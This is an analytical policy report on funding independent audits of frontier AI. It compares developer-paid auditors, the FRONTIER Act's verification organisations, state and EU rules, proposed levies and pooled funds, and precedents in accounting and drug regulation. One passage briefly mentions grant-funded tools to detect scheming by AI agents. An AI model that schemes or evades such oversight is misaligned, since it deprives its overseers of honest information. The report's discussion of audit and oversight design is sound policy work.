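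Bonsall's point about information probably matters more for AI than for bonds, because a bond analyst can learn a lot from published accounts, while an AI auditor depends on the access the developer grants. A developer that pays for an audit has some reason to help it run smoothly. One that pays a levy against its will may do the minimum, so a levy without a legal right of access could make auditors more independent but less informed.

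The European platform audits are the closest match of these cases, because they also involve complicated software, vague duties and few agreed benchmarks. If they are a guide, auditors paid by AI developers will report many failures on matters with a clear answer, such as whether a company ran the tests it had promised, but will be much more reluctant to say that the remaining risk is too high. An auditor funded by a levy and assigned to its client would be freer to reject the developer's own definition of acceptable risk, but would still need another definition to replace it.

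## Who pays under the AI laws passed and proposed so far?

When lawmakers call for outside audits of AI, they usually let the audited company choose and pay the auditor. Some have added rules to keep the auditor honest, and a few would also charge developers for government oversight. No major AI law yet includes a pooled fund for auditors.

### Private regulators that developers hire

Much of this legislation draws on regulatory markets, an idea that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed for AI. In their scheme, the government decides what results it wants and licenses private regulators to work out how to get them. Every developer must buy oversight from one of these regulators but can choose which. Officials then supervise a handful of regulators instead of the developers, and can revoke the licence of any regulator whose clients fall short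 of those results.

There is a good case for private regulation, because governments are slow and find it hard to hire AI experts. Private regulators competing for clients would have a reason to invent better and cheaper tests. The scheme also needs little public money, because the developers pay for the oversight.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, proposed voluntary certification in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Developers certified by a government-approved private body would be protected from some lawsuits over what users did with their models. That protection would make developers want the certificate even if the inspection behind it was poor, as with the credit ratings that bank rules rely on.

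Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to judge from results whether competition has made private regulators lenient. That would be much easier with car crashes, which are common enough to count, than with AI catastrophes.

Supporters of the main bill in Congress still describe verification as a market. Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent AI verification, praised the bill for building "a competitive marketplace of independent verifiers".

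### The two audits in the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. The bill would require two kinds of audit for developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

The first is a yearly check on whether a developer has followed its own published safety framework. It applies to developers that, over the past three years, have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. Outsiders have rarely done this check.

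For the second, more ambitious audit, developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also need an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the government. The IVO would judge whether the developer's precautions were good enough and report at least every six months. Under the bill, precautions are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Auditors would at least have a standard that the developer didn't write, though two honest auditors could easily disagree about whether a model meets it.

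In both cases the developer must "retain" the auditor, so it does the choosing. For the yearly check, the bill adds two rules about money:

- The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount can depend on the results.
- The developer can't hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other.

The first rule stops a developer from offering a bonus for a clean report, but not from replacing an auditor after a harsh one. The bill also doesn't limit how often a developer can switch auditors, so the auditor still has a reason to be lenient.

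The second rule's effect depends on what counts as a financial interest, which the bill doesn't define. Owning shares in the developer must count, but an ordinary audit fee can't, or nobody could do the work for pay. Other cases fall in between, such as Accenture, which has a joint business group with Anthropic. A strict reading would rule Accenture out, while a loose one would let it carry on.

The bill doesn't repeat either rule for the IVO, even though the IVO's findings matter more. Instead, a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 180 days to write regulations on the IVO's independence. These must cover conflicts of interest and make IVOs report where their money comes from. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must also find that the applicant "has demonstrated its independence from the artificial intelligence industry".

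It is hard to see how an organisation funded by fees from AI developers could demonstrate this. The Under Secretary could decide that ordinary fees don't count, as financial regulators do with accountants. Stricter regulations might cap the share of an IVO's income that comes from any one client, but so few developers are large enough to need an IVO that a low cap might leave no IVO able to operate. The Under Secretary probably couldn't create a pooled fund instead, because under the bill the developer hires the IVO and the office has no power to collect money for audits.

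### What an auditor would risk by being lenient

The bill also protects IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they have assessed. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury, and they would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The protection has a practical basis, since a small nonprofit could hardly buy insurance against a billion-dollar disaster. But it also frees IVOs from most of the fear of lawsuits that helps keep financial auditors careful.

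The main threat left to an IVO is losing its licence. The Under Secretary must revoke it if models the IVO has verified turn out not to be acceptably safe, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This exception is sensible because an IVO that finds a fault can protect itself by reporting it. The discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June had no such exception.

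The threat only works if somebody finds out that the first assessment was wrong. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings, much like the re-checks in Gujarat. But the bill doesn't require these checks, and the Under Secretary could make the developer obtain the second assessment, so the same company might hire both auditors.

The bill is stronger on access. Developers would have to give both kinds of auditor timely access to the records, systems and staff they reasonably need. An IVO would have to describe any important limits on its access in its report and send the report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. A developer that refused an IVO access could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. If Congress ever created a levy, it could keep these rules as they are, since a levy alone would give auditors no right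 of access.

The sponsors seem to know that independence could be a problem. The bill requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the market for IVOs, including how many there are, whether they can meet demand, what threatens their independence and what Congress should change. A pooled fund is an obvious option for the office to consider, but its first report wouldn't be due until a year after the bill became law, and Congress wouldn't have to act on it.

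### The fee that shrank

The FRONTIER Act includes a compulsory charge on AI firms, but a very small one. Every year, large developers would have to register with the Under Secretary and say who owns them. They would pay a fee "sufficient to offset the expenses" of running the register. A developer that didn't pay would owe a penalty of $10,000 a day. The fee couldn't pay for an audit, or even for licensing auditors.

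Obernolte and Trahan had proposed more funding in a June discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would have put the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, in charge of licensing IVOs and authorised $100 million a year for the Center for fiscal years 2027 to 2029. Congress would still have had to appropriate the money, and even the full amount would have been about half the average annual value of Anthropic's contract with Accenture.

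The draft also let the Center charge fees to IVOs and large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The fees could cover the full cost of the Center's work under the draft's frontier AI rules, but no more. They would have gone into a separate Treasury account, and the Center could have spent them without an appropriation from Congress.

In the terms used earlier, this was a user fee. It would have funded the supervision of auditors, and probably some research too, because the Center's duties included testing models itself and studying how to assess them. It wouldn't have funded the required audits, since each large developer still had to retain its own IVO. Although the fee would have been charged to IVOs, developers might have ended up paying it, because an IVO could add the cost to its bill.

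Still, the account is the closest either bill comes to a levy. To make it a levy that funds auditors, Congress would have needed to let the Center assign IVOs to developers and pay the IVOs from the account. It would also have needed to raise the limit on fees to cover the cost of the audits. The draft wouldn't have provided lasting funding, because the section that created the fees was due to expire after three years.

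The July bill drops all of this funding but gives the new Under Secretary roughly the Center's supervisory role. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office says the official's duties include writing the rules, licensing IVOs and receiving incident reports. The bill authorises no budget for these duties. Unless Congress supplies one separately, IVOs would be paid by their clients while their supervisor could barely afford to check their work.

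### The states

Illinois has gone furthest among the states. Its SB 315 requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the Transparency Coalition, a group that campaigns for AI legislation. SB 315 also has rules on what the auditor can see and what the company must publish. Since the developer must get the audit, it presumably finds and pays the auditor.

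As the Transparency Coalition describes them, California's SB 813 and AB 1405 set up the supervision of AI auditors but don't settle who will pay them. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency will bring together working groups to write standards and procedures for independent verification organizations. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and bans anyone who isn't on it from selling or carrying out an AI audit. Both measures could still be useful to a later levy, because a fund administrator would need a list of qualified auditors to choose from.

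Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its HB 797 required a legislative commission to study the licensing of IVOs and recommend a law, which legislators may consider in early 2027.

The Transparency Coalition compares the new auditors to the big accounting firms and cites Arthur Andersen's collapse after Enron as proof that auditors' reputations are at stake. The comparison explains why payment gets so little attention in these laws. Companies have chosen and paid their own accountants for generations, so legislators who model AI auditing on financial auditing will probably adopt the same arrangement.

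Under New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, developers deal mainly with a state office and don't have to hire an auditor. Any charge for running that office would be a user fee, like the one in the June draft, and would pay officials rather than outside auditors.

### Europe and the White House accord

The EU's AI Act comes closer to separating the auditor from the company. The European Commission's AI Office can test a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, so the developer doesn't choose them. The act as passed in 2024 has no clause requiring the developer to pay for the test, so the AI Office's tests depend on the EU's budget. Under the Digital Services Act, by contrast, the largest platforms pay the Commission a yearly fee for supervising them.

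For routine outside testing in Europe, by contrast, companies appoint the evaluators themselves. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the act, expects them to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models. A company can go without an evaluator if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched properly and found nobody qualified.

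That second exception lets a company meet the code without using an evaluator if there are too few good ones. The FRONTIER Act has a similar gap, because the duty to hire an IVO starts only a year after the government licenses one that has room for a client. Both requirements depend on a supply of auditors that somebody has to fund before the first audit. Developers normally pay only once there is an audit, whereas a levy could fund staff training and test development in advance.

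The voluntary accord that technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is weaker than any of these laws because it lets each company make its own arrangements with an auditor.

| Law or proposal | Duty | Who selects | Who pays | Independence rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Check that the developer followed its own framework | Developer | Developer | No pay for results; no financial interest either way |
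| FRONTIER Act, IVO | Judge whether precautions are adequate | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Developer, by implication | Left mostly to regulations |
| June 2026 draft | Both of the above | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Developer, plus possible fees for the supervisor | Left mostly to regulations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly independent audit | Presumably the developer | Presumably the developer | Auditor must be independent |
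| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Standards and a register for auditors | Not settled | Not settled | Working groups to write standards |
| EU AI Act, official tests | Developer must cooperate if the AI Office tests a model | AI Office | EU budget | Outside experts must be independent |
| EU Code of Practice | Outside evaluation of the riskiest models | Developer | Developer, in practice | Evaluator must be independent and qualified |
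| White House accord | None that anyone can enforce | Company | Company, unless it agrees otherwise | Voluntary |

### Where the federal bill stands

Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act. In September 2026, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Bills lapse at the end of each two-year Congress, so the sponsors will have to introduce it again unless it passes before early January.

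Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and Trahan has been rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relayed a Politico report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. That would give auditors more work and make it more important who pays them.

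Trahan released a summary of the new version on 19 November, but the full text had not appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Without the text, it is unclear whether she has changed the rules on payment or brought back the wider fees. Ted Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

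The biggest known change in the new version is that states could keep laws that protect the public more than the federal law does. Both earlier versions would have overridden (preempted) state law to some degree. The June draft would have done so for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July bill would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in several areas, including outside audits.

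Under the July wording, a state that made developers pay into a fund for auditors would have faced a strong argument that it was imposing a new obligation about audits. Under the new wording, the state could reply that auditors with no financial tie to the developer protect the public better. A court might disagree, since a rule about who pays isn't obviously a safety rule, but the state would at least have a chance to try a levy before Congress did.

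A state levy would meet opposition from the industry. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, wants a single set of national rules. In May 2026 it asked Connecticut's governor to veto SB 5, a broad AI bill, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it. A levy in one state would give the industry another objection, because the state would be charging companies for audits of models that people use everywhere. If several states imposed levies, a developer could pay several funds to examine the same model, unless the states shared auditors or accepted each other's reports.

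## What levies and pooled funds have been proposed for AI auditing?

Since 2022, several groups of researchers have suggested paying AI auditors from a common fund. Their proposals are still rough, and only one of the main ones gives a levy rate. The researchers also disagree about whether AI firms should have to pay.

### A central fund, and fees for a regulator

An early suggestion came from *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which compared American audit schemes in fields such as finance, food and health care to see what AI policy could learn from them. Ten of the schemes used outside auditors. In six of these, including the ones for children's products and company accounts, the audited company chose and paid a private firm to do the audit. In the other four, including nursing-home inspections, a regulator chose an auditor who worked for the government.

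Most proposals for AI would have a neutral body choose and pay private auditors, but none of the ten cases worked this way. Gujarat shows that this arrangement can work, but American regulators seem to have little experience of it.

Besides the Gujarat experiment, Raji and colleagues drew on studies of vehicle inspection. Drivers who can choose their inspector tend to pick a lenient one and are less likely to return to an emissions-testing station that has failed their car. Raji and colleagues concluded that AI companies shouldn't pay their auditors directly. They thought it would be better for a regulator or accreditation body to choose the auditor, or for a central fund to pay.

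The "or" weakens the proposal, because a central fund achieves little if companies still choose their auditors. Raji and colleagues did suggest an oversight board that could make companies change auditors, discipline bad auditors and stop auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit. They didn't settle who would pay into the fund, so the money could come from taxpayers instead of AI firms.

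*Safe before sale* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, calls for "mandatory industry fees" to keep both regulators and outside evaluators independent. It models AI oversight on the U.S. Food and Drug Administration. Developers above some size would pay part of a regulator's budget through a user fee, and the regulator would use the money to hire outside evaluators.

The institute's summary of its recommendations sets no rate or threshold, but it indicates how large the regulator should be by comparing the job to overseeing aviation, medicines or nuclear power. At the time, Britain's Civil Aviation Authority had revenue of £140 million and more than 1,000 staff, and its Office for Nuclear Regulation had around £90 million and 700 staff. The institute thought an AI agency for the whole EU would need far more. These sums no longer look large beside what AI companies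 are spending. Anthropic alone expects to spend about as much each year on its contract with Accenture as the aviation regulator received in revenue.

The institute also warned that high compliance costs could reduce the number of developers and help the biggest ones. A threshold would spare small companies the fee, but they might still have to pay for the records and tests the regulator required.

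### A voluntary share of capital spending

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that AI companies set up a common fund for outside assessments before a disaster forces them to. Its model is an association that more than 20 businessmen founded to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a German brewery in 1865 and killed someone. The association grew into TÜV, the inspection organisations that now certify cars and medical devices.

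Each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimated this contribution at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company and noted that large American companies pay similar sums for their financial audits. Contributions would rise with capital spending, and donors could add to them.

An independent nonprofit would hold the money. It would take advice from industry and civil society but would choose and pay the assessors itself. Koivula and Tlaie thought that putting a nonprofit in charge would also reduce the antitrust problems that competitors can face when they pool resources. The nonprofit would set minimum qualifications for assessors and approve their methods. An assessor that worked with only one AI company would have to stop working with it after a set period.

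Under the proposal, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, would start the fund by bringing the companies together and providing the first money.

The comparison with boilers is not very encouraging, because AI developers have less reason to want honest inspections. A brewer had a strong reason to want one because he lost his brewery if his boiler exploded. The association also insured boilers, so one member's bad boiler could cost the others money. An AI developer would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, and its competitors might gain customers from its mistakes. Koivula and Tlaie partly recognise this problem, since they say the system will eventually need strong liability laws and insurers that charge less to companies with credible assessments.

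Until then, the fund could not enforce rules on its members. Koivula and Tlaie want penalties for companies that retaliate against assessors, but a company could avoid any penalty the fund imposed by leaving it.

### A list of options, and a compulsory fund

The paper that introduced the AI Assurance Levels, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, discusses payment in a short appendix. It lists several alternatives to auditee-pays:

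- insurers could pay the auditors;
- a regulator could run a pool;
- businesses that use AI in high-stakes or regulated work could pay;
- an industry body or an independent organisation could run a levy on the whole industry;
- some combination of these could share the cost.

Brundage and colleagues say that even a small levy could sometimes pay for a large expansion of AI auditing. This is plausible, because they estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. They recommend no payment model and ask for more research, because there is little evidence about how the alternatives perform.

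They do think that payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, since an insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk. (Two of the paper's many authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which might benefit if insurers took on this role. The paper notes that its authors don't all endorse every claim in it.)

An industry body and an independent organisation would manage a levy quite differently, though the appendix treats them as interchangeable. If an industry body ran the fund, no single company could pick its own auditor, but the companies could still jointly exclude an auditor they all disliked.

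The most detailed proposal so far, by Kalkar and colleagues, avoids this problem by excluding both AI companies and auditors from running the fund. A law would require companies to pay in advance and let the fund recover unpaid charges. A separately governed administrator would hold the money and assign IVOs to companies. A company could object that an IVO had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but it couldn't name a replacement. A public body would approve the fund's budget and fees.

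They argue that AI companies should pay, rather than taxpayers, because the companies create the risks, profit from them and know the most about them. They draw on an argument from the economics of safety regulation that people who engage in a risky activity often know more about its dangers than anyone else but may not spend enough on understanding or reducing them. This explains why the industry should pay, but doesn't by itself explain why the money should go through a special fund rather than the government's general budget.

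Each company would owe an "evaluation fee" on a sliding scale, based on how much work its audits were likely to involve. That would depend on its families of models, the changes it made to them, the access auditors needed and the difficulty of the assessment. Kalkar and colleagues don't give any amounts.

A fee of this kind is fair in that a company with more to inspect pays more. But it also gives companies a new reason to hide things. A developer might call an important change to a model unimportant to avoid a higher fee, which could also help it avoid another audit. A charge on revenue or capital spending wouldn't have this effect, but it would charge two companies of the same size the same amount even if one needed far more auditing.

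Kalkar and colleagues would also charge a wider range of businesses than the other proposals would. Frontier developers would pay first, and businesses that deploy AI made by others would join as the auditing market grew. The fund would therefore cover ordinary risks, such as bias in software that screens job applicants, as well as catastrophic ones. This would raise more money, but there would be far more to audit, and the administrator would have to decide how much of a frontier developer's fee could go towards checking a school's tutoring software.

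The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* proposes using only neutral money from outside the AI industry to fund the writing of specifications that define what counts as safe and tested. AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through the engineering body MLCommons, so that people could compare different evaluators' results.

Read strictly, this rule would prohibit using a levy to fund the writing of the criteria that auditors apply, because the money would still come from AI companies. That seems too strict, since a company gains little influence by paying a charge that it can't refuse or reduce. The rule makes more sense for voluntary contributions.

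| Proposal | Who pays | Base | Who holds the money | Who picks the auditor | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raji and colleagues | Not settled | Not settled | Central fund, as one option | Regulator or accreditation body, as another option | Not settled |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Developers above a threshold, in part | Not settled | Regulator | Regulator, for the evaluators it hires | Yes |
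| Koivula and Tlaie | Leading AI companies, plus donors | 0.05% of capital spending on general-purpose AI | Independent nonprofit | The fund | No |
| Brundage and colleagues, levy option | The AI industry | Not settled | Industry body or independent organisation | Not settled | Yes, but only listed as an option |
| Kalkar and colleagues | Frontier developers, later also businesses that deploy AI | Expected work and difficulty of the audits | Separate fund administrator | Fund administrator | Yes |

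Two bills from 2026 would also tax AI, but to share its wealth with the public rather than to pay for audits. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would tax AI companies' equity to build up a public wealth fund, and Representative Greg Casar's would tax tokens or revenue to pay for jobs. A levy for auditors could be much smaller, because it only has to cover the cost of checking AI companies' work. The bills could still matter to supporters of such a levy, because a company facing a large general tax would probably resist a second charge, and legislators who had just created a levy might be tempted to spend the proceeds on something more popular than auditors.

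### When contributors can stop paying

Koivula and Tlaie suggested building their fund out of the existing AI Safety Fund. The four founding members of the Frontier Model Forum set that fund up in October 2023 with donors including Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. According to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, it totals more than $10 million, about 1% of what Anthropic expects to invest in its five-year arrangement with Accenture.

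The fund pays for research on testing AI rather than for audits of its contributors. It has made two rounds of grants. In the second, 11 recipients shared just over $5 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* in December 2025. More than 100 had applied. The recipients included Apollo Research, for tools to detect scheming by AI agents, and Faculty, which is now part of Accenture and tests Anthropic's models.

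An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, originally ran the AI Safety Fund with advice from a committee of independent experts, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum, which is the contributing companies' own association, took over. The fund has given money to organisations that evaluate those companies.

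That shows how easily a voluntary fund can lose its independence, though it doesn't mean the grants are biased. Koivula and Tlaie cited Meridian's role as a precedent for independent management at the end of July 2025, weeks after Meridian had said it would close. If a fund's manager closes, a law could require another independent body to take over, while a voluntary fund is likely to fall back on whoever is willing to do the work.

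The Frontier Model Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow research projects on urgent problems. It hasn't announced a third round on the scale of the first two, and nothing obliges the companies to refill the fund. When Anthropic endorsed pooled funding in September 2026, it already shared a pooled fund with three other companies. The four could have enlarged that fund and used it to pay for audits at any time in the previous three years.

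Meta better protected the funding for its Oversight Board, an outside body that hears users' appeals about what Meta removes from its platforms or leaves up. Kalkar and colleagues write that Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to cover six years and has since added more. A company owned by the trust employs the board members under contract. Meta can't dismiss them, because separate trustees, who serve fixed terms, must approve ending any contract early.

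These are strong protections for money that Meta has already given, but they don't require Meta to give more, and the board has no other source of income. A board with six years of funding can risk annoying Meta in the first year, but by the fifth its members and staff will be wondering about the next payment. Meta could then put pressure on them without making threats, by delaying its decision on further funding.

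A fund with several contributors depends less on any one of them, but if it is voluntary, they can leave. Suppose five AI companies each pay $20 million a year into a voluntary fund, and the fund's auditor concludes that one of them shouldn't release its new model. If that company leaves, the fund loses a fifth of its income, and the other four must either pay $25 million each or accept fewer audits. They may also wonder why they are paying to be inspected when a competitor is not.

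If a company leaves a voluntary fund over a critical report, the auditor who wrote it might lose very little, since the fund could assign that auditor to another company. But the people running the fund would have a reason to choose a more lenient auditor next time, so pooling the money would shift the pressure to be lenient from the auditor to the administrator. The companies with the most to hide are also the most likely to leave, so over time the fund might inspect only the companies that need it least.

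Donors can create a pool without the companies' money. In October 2026, the nonprofit SFC offered $5 million to $20 million for inspections in which AI developers help check each other's safety before releasing models, according to the Chinese-language report *公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金* (杨, 2026). Tallinn promised at least $5 million. An independent organisation with auditing expertise would lead each inspection and hire a rival developer as a contractor to supply experts and computing power. The inspected company would have no contribution to threaten to withdraw, but the inspection would still need its consent.

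Under a compulsory levy, a company can't stop paying into the fund while it still sells AI in the country. The fund's income isn't guaranteed, because the company can lobby the legislature to cut or abolish the levy. But lobbying is slower and more public than not renewing a donation, and any cut would usually apply to the company's competitors too.

### If nobody has to act on the findings

Even a well-funded, independent auditor can only report what it finds. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the developer normally then decides whether to fix the problem, disclose it or delay the model. If no law requires companies to respond to a bad report, a levy might do little more than pay for better reports.

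Britain offers some evidence for this objection. Its AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year from the government, by Brundage and colleagues' count, so it doesn't depend on fees from developers. But the Ada Lovelace Institute concluded in July 2026 that the AI Security Institute's testing relied on companies' voluntary cooperation and had no connection to regulatory action. It called for a regulator that could demand access to models, set conditions for their release and step in when they caused harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The Ada Lovelace Institute had earlier called voluntary evaluation "testing without teeth" in *Safety first?*.

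Some campaigners for stricter AI laws argue that evaluations do harm. They say that evaluation groups attract money and talented people that could have gone toward getting laws passed. They also object that evaluations let a developer carry on until an outsider shows that a particular model is dangerous, when the developer should have to show that the model is safe. On this view, a levy would make matters worse by creating a larger, permanent group of evaluators whose work made the companies look responsible.

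Supporters of evaluation reply that legislators find it easier to require something that already exists. The exceptions for a shortage of evaluators in the EU's Code of Practice and the FRONTIER Act give this some support. It is hard to judge whether evaluations have made laws easier to pass or distracted people from passing them, because nobody knows what the same people would have achieved as campaigners. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, so the complaint that no law requires them is already out of date.

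A law can require an audit without requiring the developer to act on the findings. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which the U.S. government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation must evaluate models before release. The Center couldn't block a release, and a developer could proceed if the Center missed its deadline. The institute points out that such a rule binds developers only to the extent that the Center has the staff and tools to keep up with evaluations.

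Under this rule, funding would have a direct legal effect. An evaluator that couldn't afford to finish on time would not delay a release, while a well-funded one could at least ensure that every model has a report before its public release. A levy would therefore be more useful than in a purely voluntary system, even though the evaluator still couldn't block a release.

The law that creates a levy could also require a developer to answer the auditor's report in writing, or to wait for a regulator's decision before releasing a model with a serious fault. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to direct federal agencies to penalise developers that fail to evaluate their models properly and deal with the risks. Kalkar and colleagues call audit findings "evidence, not verdicts" and would leave regulators, courts, insurers and buyers, rather than the auditors,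 to decide what to do about them. They would also let an auditor report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a company couldn't pass by withholding information.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal answers the objection about the burden of proof more firmly than the other proposals for funding auditors. Developers would pay compulsory fees and would also need approval before putting a model on the market. To get approval, they would have to show that the model was safe enough. This would require much more from a legislature than a levy does, and the industry would fight it much harder. Koivula and Tlaie's voluntary fund could start without legislation, but it could not make a company act on its assessors' findings.

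## What happened when other sectors charged firms for their own oversight?

Firms in accounting, medicine, nuclear power, social media and finance already have to pay for oversight of their industries, though none pays in quite the way the AI proposals describe. In the first four industries, the money mostly funds an official body's own staff. In finance, it funds private reviewers, but each firm pays for its own review. These charges still have a long enough record to suggest how firms fight them and when paying gives firms influence.

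### Accounting: a fee for the auditors' supervisor

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after Enron's collapse. The PCAOB (2025) describes itself as a nonprofit corporation that oversees the audits of public companies. It registers accounting firms, writes auditing standards, inspects the firms' work and punishes auditors who break the rules.

Section 109 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act lets the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) charge an "accounting support fee", which can't exceed the board's costs. Companies with publicly traded shares pay most of it, in proportion to their market value, and the smallest are exempt. Brokers and dealers pay the rest. For 2026 the fee totals $306.0 million, of which companies owe $280.3 million, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB to tighten budget in 2026*.

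The board enforces payment by barring auditors from signing a clean opinion on a company's accounts while the company is behind on its fee. A levy on AI firms could work the same way if developers needed an audit report before releasing a model.

None of this money pays for an audit, since companies still hire and pay their own accountants. The companies pay the fee and the board inspects the accounting firms, which makes it harder for an accounting firm to use the fee as a threat.

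The board inspects the largest accounting firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. In 2024, its inspectors found that 39% of the audits they examined lacked enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion, down from 46% the year before. The inspectors choose many audits that look risky, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. It is still high for a profession with licences and detailed standards.

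Some evidence suggests that the inspections help. Several countries refused to let the board inspect local accounting firms that audited companies listed in the United States. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared these firms with foreign firms that the board could inspect. The inspectable auditors warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulated profits. Countries that kept inspectors out may differ in other ways that affect these results. Clients paid the auditors in both groups, so supervision seems to have improved audits without any change in who paid for them. This is a good argument for spending a levy on a supervisor first.

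The board's worst scandal was unrelated to the fee. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG, one of the four biggest accounting firms, obtained confidential lists of which of its audits the board planned to inspect. Board employees who had moved to KPMG, or wanted to, leaked the lists. KPMG staff then reviewed some of those audits again before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges over this and cheating on internal exams.

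### The attempt to abolish the board

The PCAOB depends much more on the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) than on the companies that pay it. The SEC appoints the board's members and approves its budget and fee every year. Since a 2010 Supreme Court decision, it has also been able to dismiss members without showing misconduct.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax and spending bill that would have abolished the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board and given its work to the SEC. The Senate planned to pass the bill under a procedure that needs only a simple majority but is limited to budget matters. In June the parliamentarian advised that abolishing the board didn't qualify, and the Senate dropped the provision. In July the board's chair, Erica Williams, left after the SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins, asked her to resign.

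The PCAOB survived, but its 2026 budget fell 9.4%, from $399.7 million to $362.1 million, according to Accounting Today's *SEC OKs slimmer budget and salaries for PCAOB*. The chair's salary fell by 52% and the other members' by 42%. The fee fell by 18.4%, or around $69 million, and the pay cuts for five board members can account for only a little of that.

Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move* reported that board member Kara Stein defended the old approach to pay. She pointed out that the law lets the board match private-sector salaries, and said this had been essential to regulating a complex profession. An AI fund would face the same dispute over pay, and probably a worse one, because it would have to recruit people whom AI companies also want to hire.

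Atkins said that the fee "functions as a tax on public companies", according to the law firm King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026). He had a point, since companies can't refuse to pay it. But the resemblance to a tax made it easy for him to present a cut in supervision as tax relief, and supporters of an AI levy should expect the same argument.

Federal budget rules can also apply to money that didn't come from taxpayers. The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) notes that the White House budget office treats the board's budget as subject to sequestration, or automatic cuts to federal spending. The board had to hold back $22.8 million in 2025 and must hold back $20.6 million in 2026. It gets each year's money back the next year, so the cuts delay spending more than they reduce it. Still, a law creating an AI fund would need to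 exempt it explicitly from sequestration for the fund to spend everything it collects.

### Drug reviews and their deadlines

The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies can sell new drugs. By the late 1980s its reviews often took more than two years, and drug companies and patients, especially people with AIDS, wanted faster decisions. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay the FDA fees to hire more reviewers. The FDA can collect the fees only if Congress keeps its own funding for drug reviews above a minimum, so the fees add to public money instead of replacing it.

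The law sets the total that fees should raise each year, adjusted for inflation and workload. A fifth comes from fees on applications and the rest from a yearly fee on each approved product. In fiscal year 2026, the fee was about $4.7 million for an application with clinical data and about $440,000 for each approved product. The programme raises roughly $1.5 billion a year.

The FDA now depends heavily on the fees it charges drug companies. By 2018, these fees paid about 80% of the salaries of the staff who review new drugs, according to *FDA Approval and Regulation of Pharmaceuticals, 1983–2018* (Darrow, Avorn and Kesselheim, 2020).

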